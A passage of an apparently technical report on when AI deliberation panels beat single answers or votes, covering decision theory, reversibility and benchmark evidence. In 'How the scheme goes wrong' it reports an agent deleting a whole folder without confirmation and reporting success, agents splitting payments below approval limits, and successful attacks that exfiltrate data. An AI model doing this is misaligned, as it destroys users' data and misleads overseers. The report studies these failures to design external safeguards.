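The method can save a lot of computation. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, reports that an Othello program built this way won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep, while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. The program relied on statistics from Othello about what searching further was likely to find. A firm needs the same kind of information about its panel, gathered from the kinds of decisions the firm makes.

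Value-of-information theory also offers a first check that requires only the present error rate, not a trial. Hay and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker's expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the contract example, perfect information is worth *eL* per case. If one call gets 4% of renewals wrong at $200 each, no panel can be worth more than $8 a contract. The firm can therefore rule out deliberation for any class in which *c* is higher than *eL*.

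Within this theory, *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a computation can't have negative value, leaving aside the resources it uses, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result and keep the earlier decision. The table can still have negative rows because a system that automatically replaces the first answer with the panel's joint answer gives up that option, so its decisions can get worse.

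The firm can still benefit from the panel if it treats a disagreement with the single model as a reason for review, rather than taking the panel's answer as final. In the class of irreversible commitments, the single model is right and the panel wrong in 6% of cases, and the reverse holds in 4%. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two disagree only in those cases, and that a lawyer settles each dispute for $10,000 and is right nine times in ten. Accuracy on the disputed contracts rises from 60% with the single model to 90%. This adds 3 points across the class, worth $60,000 a contract. After subtracting $500 for the panel and an average of $1,000 for the lawyer, the firm gains $58,500 a contract, compared with a loss of $40,500 when the panel's answer was final. But with only twelve such contracts a year, it might make sense for a lawyer to read all of them.

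Referral to a person also matters because a panel can beat a single call and still not be reliable enough to act on. Lei and colleagues derive a threshold for answering. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and an unnecessary refusal loses *R*, a system should answer only when its probability of being right is at least (*L* − *R*) / (1 + *L*). With *R* at 2, the threshold is 50% when the penalty for an error is 5 and 94% when it is 50. A panel that raises accuracy from 85% to 90% would be useful in the first case, but in the second it should still refer the question to a person.

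Ranking methods by benefit per dollar is not optimal in general, as Tuisov points out. Suppose that on amended contracts a vote costs an extra $1 and saves $100, while deliberation costs an extra $25 and saves $600. The vote returns 100 times its cost and deliberation only 24 times, but deliberation leaves the firm $575 better off, compared with $99 for the vote. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), choosing the best of the models' first drafts had a cost-quality ratio 15 times better than deliberation. The ratio isn't needed to choose between them, because every deliberation method in the test cost more and gave worse results.

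### Defining classes before any result exists

A decision class groups cases that can reasonably share one value for each of *a*, *b*, *L* and *c*. Five features determine most of these values, and the firm can record all five before any model answers.

| Feature | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of question | Calculation, search of a document, estimate or judgement | Members can check some arguments better than others, which changes *a* and *b* |
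| Loss | A band, such as under $1,000, $1,000 to $100,000, or more | Sets *L* |
| Reversibility | Who could undo the decision, until when and at what price | Changes *L*, and may make waiting worthwhile |
| Time available | Minutes, days or weeks | Limits the number of rounds and adds the cost of delay to *c* |
| Outcome | When and how the firm will learn whether it was right, if ever | Determines whether the firm's own records can show *a* and *b* |

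The firm should write down the classes before it sees any comparison between the panel and the present method. Otherwise someone can keep regrouping the cases until deliberation appears to help in one of the groups. If deliberation has no effect and the firm tests twenty separate classes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The loss should reflect what usually happens after a mistake, including any repair. Suppose a wrong renewal costs $1,100 if nobody notices it and $100 if someone cancels it in time, and staff catch nine out of ten. The expected loss is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,100 = $200, the figure in the contract example. If the contract had no cancellation period, the same mistake would belong in a higher band. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step limits the corrections available later, so its loss includes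 everything that follows from it. A firm that estimates the loss from each step separately will set *L* too low for that early step.

Many losses, such as the harm from wrong advice to a customer, don't appear in a firm's accounts. People find it easier to compare cases of this kind than to put an amount on each. Lei and colleagues used best-worst scaling, in which judges see four cases at a time and pick the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model then combines the choices into a single scale. The scale is relative, so to put dollar values on it, a firm would need to include a few cases whose losses it can estimate directly.

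It is easy to overlook that in some classes of decision, a firm sees the outcome of only one choice. A firm that approves a supplier will find out whether the supplier delivers, but if it rejects the supplier, it will probably never know, so its records won't show which rejections were mistaken. Testing whether deliberation improves such decisions requires another standard of correctness, such as a review by independent experts.

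Reversing a decision takes more than a saved copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. A wrong entry in the firm's own contract database can meet all three, but a notice of termination fails the third as soon as the other company reads it. Restoring the old state can also do damage. In the paper's tests, putting back a saved file erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

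Even with these definitions, people disagree about individual cases. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility grades for 536 software tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Only 75 of the 148 ratings from the review matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The review was not independent, so it doesn't measure how accurate the grades are. A firm should still expect similar disputes and agree on written rules that assign the stricter class when there is doubt.

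A grade can also depend on what people do with the output. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, from reading records to moving funds, filing official reports and creating further agents. It counts recommendations as fully reversible, which is right as long as someone considers each one. But if staff approve whatever the system recommends, a wrong recommendation does as much harm as taking the wrong action.

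### When waiting is worth more than talking

When a decision is irreversible, it may be worth waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop land. An owner who preserves the land this year can develop it next year, but development is permanent. If better information about the consequences is coming, preserving the land has additional value because the owner remains free to act on that information. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

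Suppose a firm can sign a ten-year supply contract that it can't cancel. It will bring in $3 million if demand holds up, which is 60% likely, and lose $2 million if demand doesn't. Signing today is worth 0.6 × $3 million − 0.4 × $2 million = $1 million on average. If a market report in three months will show whether demand will hold up, the firm can wait and sign only if the news is good, which is worth 0.6 × $3 million = $1.8 million on average. Waiting therefore adds $800,000, less whatever the delay costs. If the firm could cancel the contract for free as soon as the report came out, it would gain nothing by waiting.

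This is an argument for postponing a decision, and it doesn't apply to deliberation. A panel that discusses the same file for twenty minutes gets no new information. It may help most by identifying which fact is missing, so that someone can wait for it or ask. In *CASEL* (2026), a design for AI agents that use software tools, the agent asks the user when the intention behind a request is unclear, because generating more answers can't reveal it.

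The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the owner decided. A firm that can judge a supplier only by trading with it would learn nothing from waiting, and might do better to place a small trial order.

Delay can also do harm. In the example, waiting is worse than deciding now if the chance that the other company will withdraw its offer in the meantime is above 44%. If the firm holds an option that lapses on Friday, letting it lapse is as irreversible as using it, so Arrow and Fisher's argument is no longer a reason to wait.

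For short delays, the break-even rule needs only one more term. If each minute of delay costs *h* and deliberation takes *t* minutes longer, it pays when (*a* − *b*)*L* exceeds *c* + *ht*. Suppose a thief is spending $100 a minute on a stolen card, a panel would take three minutes, and its net effect (*a* − *b*) is 4 percentage points on a $5,000 loss. The panel would save an average of $200, but the delay would cost $300. The bank can avoid this choice by freezing the card before the panel deliberates, since a freeze is easy to lift.

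### Classing by use or by loss

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness, and companies that develop or use such systems have additional duties. Sorting by use is practical because a company knows the class before the first case arrives, an outsider can check it, and nobody has to estimate the loss from each decision.

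However, a use is too broad a category for deciding when to deliberate. One recruitment system might remove duplicate applications, arrange interviews and reject candidates. Mistakes in these tasks cause very different losses, and deliberation probably has different net effects on them. The list of high-risk uses also has a different purpose, protecting people's health, safety and rights, so a $2 million contract between two companies can fall outside it and still ruin one of them. Neither a high-risk label nor a large sum of money shows whether deliberation improves a decision.

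Classifying each decision by its loss solves this problem, but it requires estimating the loss every time, and someone may have an interest in keeping the estimate low. Combining the two methods seems best. The use determines which rules apply and who is accountable, and within each use the firm separates decisions by kind of question, loss and reversibility, using facts already in the case file.

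### How the scheme goes wrong

The most obvious mistake is to let the model that proposes an action also judge how much is at stake. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of instructions moved from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking for confirmation, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because of a lack of funds. A gate that relied on these agents to flag high-stakes actions would have let both through.

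Telling a model the stakes doesn't reliably make it decline to answer when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models an explicit penalty for wrong answers and let them decline to answer. When the penalty was so high that they should have declined most questions, they still answered almost all of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty was in the prompt. Wording seems to have more influence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work by Kim and Jung in which an instruction to abstain had a larger effect on abstention rates than the size of the penalty.

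The calculation therefore belongs in ordinary software outside the model. *CASEL* fixes a base severity for each tool in advance, using auditable facts such as whether the tool can change data or transfer money. It then scales that severity by the amount or the number of records involved. The model can't lower the base severity by describing its action as routine. *Honesty over Accuracy* instead trains the model with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. Models trained for one penalty did better than a single model that had to adjust to different penalties, which suggests that a firm could use a differently trained model for each loss band.

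A limit on single decisions also gives people a reason to split them. If payments above $5,000 go to a panel, an employee can send $20,000 as five payments of $4,000. An AI agent may do the same without intending to evade the limit, because it works through a task in small steps. The firm should therefore add up the amounts for the same supplier, project or customer over a period and apply the limit to the total. Harm can also build up across different kinds of actions. For example, reading a confidential file and opening an outside web page may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file.

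Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for such sequences. Once the agent has read data, the rule moves any action that could send data out into the strictest class, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed records of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have stopped that action for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before any change to data. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. All eleven additional catches depended on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak, and every run came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rule is unlikely to stop every attack elsewhere. Still, it added few approval requests, which is encouraging for rules that take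 earlier steps into account.

A class can also be too broad for one net effect to apply to all its decisions. In the example, deliberation has a net effect of 3 points on the 400 amended contracts, or 12 more right decisions a year. Suppose that 300 of them have changes to prices and dates, which members can check against the documents, and that the net effect on these is 5 points. The other 100 have changes to liability clauses that call for judgement, and the net effect on these is −3 points. The average is still 3 points, but deliberating on only the first group would gain $292,500 a year instead of $230,000.

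An average loss can mislead even more. Deliberation corrects 24 of the 400 decisions and spoils 12. If the corrected contracts have an average of $10,000 at stake and the spoiled ones $50,000, the firm saves $240,000 and loses $600,000. After paying $10,000 for the panel, it is $370,000 worse off, although the rule predicted a gain of $230,000 from the class averages. A firm can detect this by adding up the actual losses on corrected and spoiled cases instead of multiplying two averages. Narrower classes also reduce the problem, but each has fewer cases for measuring the effect. *ECMR* (2026), a system that decides during a discussion whether to continue, compares the resources another step would use with the expected reduction in error in the case at hand. That requires estimating *a* and *b* for a single case, which is much harder than estimating an average for a class.

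## Evidence on questions with a checkable answer

Researchers have mostly tested deliberation on mathematics problems, factual questions and multiple-choice tests, because a program can mark the answers. Panels usually beat a single answer, but a vote usually does too, so a panel is best compared with a vote that has the same budget.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi and colleagues tested three methods on 1,698 questions from seven sets: one copy of a small model answering alone, five copies voting on their first answers, and five copies exchanging answers twice before voting. The gain from voting is the second score minus the first, and the gain from the exchange is the third minus the second. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column shows the gain from the exchange for Llama-3.1-8B.

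| Question set | Questions | One answer | Vote | Debate | Gain from voting | Gain from exchange | Gain from exchange, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | +17.6 | −23.0 | −7.0 |
| School mathematics | 300 | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | +6.9 | −5.3 | −8.0 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −3.3 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | +4.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
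| Sentence completion | 300 | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Common sense | 300 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | −5.3 |
| Which of two replies people preferred | 300 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Average of the seven sets | | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | +4.9 | −3.1 | −3.1 |

Voting raised Llama's score by an average of 10.4 points, and the debate then lowered it by 3.1. The vote used five calls per question, and the debate used fifteen.

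Most of Qwen's loss came from the two mathematics sets. Qwen got 81% of the arithmetic right when it answered alone, but members averaged 54% in the first round of debate. The longer prompt or the 512-token limit on each answer may have disrupted the calculations, so persuasion may not be the main cause of the loss. On the other five sets, the exchange raised Qwen's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points and lowered Llama's by 1.4. Sets of 126 to 300 questions are too small to distinguish effects of that size from zero.

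Choi and colleagues found much the same with stronger models. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics from 75.7% to 94.3%, and debate raised it to 94.0%. After one exchange of answers, three copies of GPT-4 scored within a point of their own vote on all four question sets tested.

Choi and colleagues found that whether debate beats voting can depend on how the software extracts the final answer from a model's text. When they used the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' 2023 paper, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to state the answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older rules had marked many right answers wrong because the software couldn't find them. Some of the gains in early debate papers may therefore reflect answers that were easier for a program to read.

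### Nine answers with and without an exchange

The vote in that trial used much less compute than the debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate with a nine-sample vote, which brought the compute for the two methods closer to equal. They tested 23 small models on 100 questions from each set. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Question set | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
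|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on the middle three sets. It scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on common sense, with no detectable difference on the other sets. Debate and the vote used the same number of answers, but debate used enough tokens for a vote of about thirty.

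During deliberation, members changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. These rates compare members with their own first answers. The nine-sample vote corrected about as many errors without any exchange, so the transcripts alone are not enough to show that deliberation helped.

On graduate-level science questions, a technical fault made debate look better than the vote. Debate scored four points higher in a pilot with seven models and 3.2 points higher with all 23. Ferreira and colleagues then discovered that their software had cut eight reasoning models off after 4,096 tokens. Models answering alone often ran out of space in the middle of a derivation, while models in a debate could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. With a limit of 40,960 tokens, debate scored 0.6 points lower than the vote (95% confidence interval for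 the difference, −2.2 to +1.0). Another fault, transcripts that overflowed the context window, made debate look 1.8 points worse than the vote across the main tests. Fixing it reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

Mixing different models did not make debate more useful. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 panels of three different models and compared each panel's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting scored 89.4%, and the gap was almost the same on a second set of questions. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy when answering alone increased voting's lead from 1.0 to 1.35 points.

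Two results among the mixed panels did favour debate. Panels of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate than with a vote. On academic questions, panels of five that included two copies of their weakest model scored 2.8 points higher. The paper reports thirty comparisons by task or by the strength of the members, so chance could account for these two. The result for strong panels still deserves attention, because a firm would normally choose strong models.

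Giving members different characters made results worse. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 eccentric characters, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Panels with characters chosen to differ as much as possible averaged 81.9%, compared with 84.4% for plain debate. Ordinary professional roles may be less harmful. When Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote, but a similar panel scored far below the vote on school mathematics.

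Methods are harder to compare on biographies because there is no way to take a majority vote. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists and checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims that the article could confirm or contradict, it supported 54.6% for a single biography, 55.6% after debate, and 64.6% across nine independent biographies. Part of the nine biographies' lead comes from pooling their claims, which reduces the effect of an unusually bad one. The user would also still need a way to get one finished biography from the nine.

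### Revising an answer without reading the others

In a debate, unlike a vote, members see one another's answers and get a second attempt. To separate these two differences, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model each revise their answer twice before a vote. Before each revision, members read the other nine answers in one condition, worked alone in another, and read solutions to unrelated problems in a third, which served as a noise control.

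The paper counts the questions answered correctly under only one of the first two conditions, which gives the help and hurt rates directly. These are the results for school mathematics problems altered to contain large, unusual numbers, with "revising alone" as the comparison method.

| Model | Questions | Debate | Revising alone | Help rate | Hurt rate | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
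| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,017 | 58.8% | 61.0% | 3.4% | 5.6% | −2.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 39.3% | 41.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% | −1.7 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 20.7% | 48.3% | 5.7% | 33.3% | −27.6 points |

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute most of Ministral's apparent decline in this test to a 350-token limit, which cut off answers so that they couldn't be marked. The decline should therefore not be read as an effect of persuasion. On hard multiple-choice questions, where they allowed 1,024 tokens, Ministral lost 3.3 points.

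On the same multiple-choice questions, Qwen scored 60.7% after debate and 66.7% after revising alone. Debate used 17,401 tokens per question, while revising alone used 6,170. The six-point gap is less certain than the reported margins of about 5.5 points suggest, because those margins treat 100 questions asked three times each as 300 separate questions.

Qwen's result in the noise condition also casts doubt on debate. On the mathematics problems, members who read solutions to unrelated problems scored 63.2%, 4.4 points more than members who read solutions to the problem they were solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have demonstrated useful steps in arithmetic, but the relevant solutions were still no more helpful.

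With Qwen, debate scored 58.8% on the mathematics problems, but members who revised alone did slightly better, so the improvement came from the second attempt and not from the exchange. Comparing debate only with a vote on first answers would have made the exchange look helpful. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote could not have scored higher than that, and debate would have led by at least 19 points.

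The second attempt probably helped so much because the prompt had limited each model to four lines on the first. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single copy ten times the output allowance and asked it to check its work, it did about as well as the whole debate or better. A single copy of Qwen scored six points higher than the debate on the multiple-choice questions. If a system asks for short answers, giving the model more room to reason is an easier first experiment than adding a panel.

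### Trials in which an exchange won

The best case for an exchange comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested 34 configurations, including votes, debates and self-revision. The main test used Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model than most in the trials above, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test. They estimated each configuration's computing time, including the time needed to move the model's weights through memory, and allowed up to about twenty times the computing time of one answer.

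They also included mixture-of-agents, in which several copies answer, then several more each read all those answers and write a new one. This second step can be repeated before a final copy writes the joint answer. The copies don't keep earlier exchanges in their prompts, as members of a debate do, so the text each one reads doesn't grow with every step.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
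|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 call | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 members, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

The vote stopped improving at around ten answers, so adding more answers would not have closed the gap. This is a serious argument for an exchange, because once a vote has levelled off, a firm that wants more accuracy from the same model has to use the extra computation differently.

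The leads are small, though. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, and debate led the vote by 1.3 points, or 13 questions. A question-by-question comparison would narrow the margin, but the table also shows each method's best result, chosen after the researchers had seen the scores. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary and the vote has only one, so they had more chances of a lucky result. The advantage of mixture-of-agents is more convincing because it appeared across many configurations.

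Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, where a vote of nine beat debate by an average of 2.0 points across their 23 small models. The larger model may have made better use of its peers' arguments. The debates were also set up differently. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best result from four members over two rounds, while Ferreira and colleagues used three members over three rounds, so a third of their answers came from a last round that probably added little.

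The two trials of self-revision also seem to disagree. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a model revising its own answer did worse than one that answered once. But Wunderlich's model had already reasoned step by step, while the models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested had only four lines for their first attempt and could still gain from more reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna also took a vote among ten revised answers.

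Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, tested a more practical task: identifying features that an online shop's product descriptions leave out, such as the neckline of a dress or the shape of a ring. Pairs of models looked at the picture and title of each of 1,610 products, chose from a list of options, and then read each other's reasons. Debate improved on a single answer for every model in the main comparison, which included GPT-4o and o1. It also reportedly beat a vote that also used ten calls, by 87.91% to 86.69%, but that lead of about 20 products is too small to settle whether debate is better than voting. Still, this kind of question suits deliberation, because a model that overlooked a detail in the picture can look again when the other points it out.

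### How many rounds, and how to settle the answer

The evidence on the number of rounds is more consistent. Ferreira and colleagues ran ten mixed panels for one to five rounds, with a vote at the end. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% with no exchange to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. On common-sense questions, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after one exchange and fell to 78.6% after four. The weakest panels gained the most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but later lost some of that gain.

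The other trials had similar results. Huang and Caragea found that scores rose for one or two rounds of debate and then fell or fluctuated. In the trial by Choi and colleagues, Qwen's average dropped from 73.8% after two exchanges to 70.5% after five. Wunderlich and colleagues got their highest debate scores with two rounds, meaning one exchange. They also found that, up to about four members, adding members was a more reliable use of computation than adding rounds. Designers testing deliberation should therefore start with one exchange. A second is worth testing separately, but there is no evidence here to support a third.

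The best rule for the final answer is less clear. Wunderlich and colleagues ended their debates with a majority vote because earlier work, including *Voting or Consensus?* by Kaesberg and others (2025), had found that voting did better than other rules on reasoning tasks. That advantage may not hold for other kinds of question. Having one model combine the answers can work well or badly. It is the last step of mixture-of-agents, which did best with Llama 3.1 70B. But in the trial by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.5% when a central copy combined the others' answers in each round, compared with 73.8% when every member read the rest. A small model that combines answers can introduce an error that a later vote won't correct.

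### What to assume about current models

None of these trials tested a leading model of 2026. Most used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 have all been superseded. Newer models could benefit more from an exchange if they are better at recognising a valid argument, and the small gain by panels of strong models is consistent with this. But larger models may also adopt the majority's answer more often. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of Qwen2.5-32B did so 95.4% of the time, the highest rate in the study. The nearest evidence on frontier models is the trial by Pappu and colleagues, in which teams that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than their best member, but the trial did not compare the teams with a vote.

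Deliberation also has less to add when accuracy is already high. If a vote is right 98% of the time, deliberation can raise accuracy by at most two points. Many of the small models that Ferreira and colleagues tested already got every arithmetic question right, so debate could not improve their scores. They point out that a frontier model has the same problem on many older tests. A firm should therefore check which questions its own system still gets wrong and whether deliberation could correct them.

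Before testing, a designer should assume that deliberation has no net effect compared with a vote on the same budget. Excluding results distorted by technical faults, most of the averages above put deliberation between three points worse and two points better than a vote. Where the model still makes many mistakes, deliberation can reasonably be expected to gain three to seven points over a single answer, but a vote would probably achieve the same gain for less money.

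If deliberation has no net effect, the money spent on it is wasted, so the default for questions with a checkable answer should be one well-reasoned answer or a vote. A trial is still worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. If each mistake costs $1,000, the 1.3-point lead that Wunderlich and colleagues found would save $13 a case, far more than most panels cost, but a three-point loss would cost $30 a case, plus the cost of the panel.

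## Evidence on forecasts, estimates and expert judgements

Panel members mostly can't check one another's forecasts and estimates, so the theory gives no strong reason to expect an exchange to beat a simple average of their first answers. Panels of different models have still done slightly better than that average, while panels of copies of one model usually have not. But the best member, answering alone, has often done better than the panel.

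### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on a single day, so the help rate and hurt rate don't apply directly. Researchers instead score each probability against what happened and average the scores over many questions. They mostly use the Brier score and log loss, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

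| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Forecasters get the best expected result on both scores by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything.

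Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident misses can dominate the average log loss. Log loss is therefore the better guide for a firm that would drop its safeguards when a forecast reaches 99%. Neither score measures whether a forecast changed a decision. If a firm acts only above 80%, a panel that correctly raises a forecast from 60% to 70% improves both scores without changing what the firm does.

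### Different models and copies of one model

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested panels of three AI models on 202 yes/no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One question was whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a certain week. Mixed panels consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while identical panels consisted of three copies of one of these models. Each member made a forecast, read the other two members' forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The panel's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

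The researchers also prepared three pieces of background information for each question. In some panels every member received all three, and in others each member received a different one. The table gives the average log loss before and after the exchange.

| Panel | Information | Before | After | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
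| Identical | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Identical | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

A fall of 0.020 is small. It means that the typical probability the panel gave to the actual outcome rose from 60.6% to 61.8%.

The result is also less secure than its *p*-value suggests, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for their number. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. The usual correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. The result for mixed panels with shared information does not meet that threshold, and it also falls short when measured with the Brier score (*p* = 0.014).

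A direct comparison of mixed and identical panels is more informative than asking which of the four results was significant. With shared information, the two changes differ by 0.040. The spreads that the paper reports imply a standard error of about 0.016 for that difference, if the two sets of changes are independent, so the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. With divided information, the gap is only about one standard error. This is moderate evidence that the mix of models matters. (The paper gives the number of forecasts by identical panels as both 606 and 202 in each condition. Its test statistics fit 202, which is what the calculation here assumes.)

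Nearly all of the deterioration in identical panels came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions. For the other two models, the change was between −0.017 and +0.009. About 67 questions per model are too few to establish that Gemini responds badly to copies of itself, but the results suggest that we shouldn't conclude that identical panels get worse in general.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a similar pattern with smaller models and a different kind of exchange. In a procedure adapted from earlier experiments with people, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each answered alone, then joined a chat and exchanged messages of about seven words. The chat ended after ten rounds or when all three declared the same answer, which happened in nearly every group.

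The tasks included counting plastic disks in photographs of a jar, rating papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. The table compares each consensus with the average of the same members' first answers. The effect size is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements.

| Task | Items | Groups | Effect size, mixed panels | Copies of one model | Most accurate member alone |
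|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disks | 14 photographs | 167 | 0.40 | No detectable gain | Gemini, better than the panel |
| Rating papers | 100 papers | 600 | 0.25 | No detectable gain | Claude, better than the panel |
| World Cup | 44 events | 175 | 0.29 | Not tested | Gemini, better than the panel |

On a fourth task, rating transcripts of an AI agent's behaviour, the consensus was again more accurate than the average.

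The effect sizes don't show how good the answers were. On the disks, the average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.195 to 0.164. A typical estimate was therefore wrong by a factor of about 2.8 before the discussion and 2.5 after it, and either error would be too large for a firm deciding how much stock to order.

The results for copies in these two trials make it less likely that mixed panels improved only because their members had thought again. That explanation was plausible because, in the mathematics trials by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a second attempt did as much good as reading other members' answers. But the copies also had a second attempt and used more computation, and they didn't gain.

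One trial is an exception to the rule that copies of the same model gain nothing from debating. Li and colleagues gave several copies of GPT-5.4-mini the same documents and asked them questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Three copies that debated did better than an average of five separate answers, with a Brier score of 0.202 compared with 0.221. This comparison is looser, because the two methods differed in more than whether the copies debated. But many of the questions depended on facts in the documents, so a copy that had missed one could correct its answer during the debate. The rule may hold mainly when the copies have nothing to check.

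### How much the trial of small models proves

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report some extremely small *p*-values, including one of 4 × 10⁻⁸³ for the disks. They drew many random sets of answers from the ones they had collected, averaged each set, and tested whether the averages of consensus answers were more accurate than the averages of individual ones. Drawing more sets makes such a *p*-value smaller without adding information, and the researchers themselves warn that repeated sampling can make any true difference look as significant as one likes. The test statistic was between 19.1 and 19.4 for all four tasks, although the tasks differed greatly in kind and size, so it seems to reflect the resampling more than the evidence.

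Paired comparisons are more useful. The researchers compared each group's consensus with the average of the three answers the group started from. These comparisons gave the effect sizes in the table, and the *p*-values were still well below 0.001.

Even these tests may overstate the evidence, because they treat the groups as independent. About twelve groups judged each photograph. If the reflections in one photograph misled all three models, discussion that helped one group would tend to help all twelve. The formula that discounts correlated estimates also applies to these groups. If the improvements of groups judging the same item correlated at 0.5, the 167 groups in the disk task would provide about as much evidence as 26 independent groups, and the result would be borderline significant. At the same correlation, the 600 groups that rated papers would provide about as much evidence as 171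 independent groups, which leaves that result fairly secure. The true correlations could be higher or lower.

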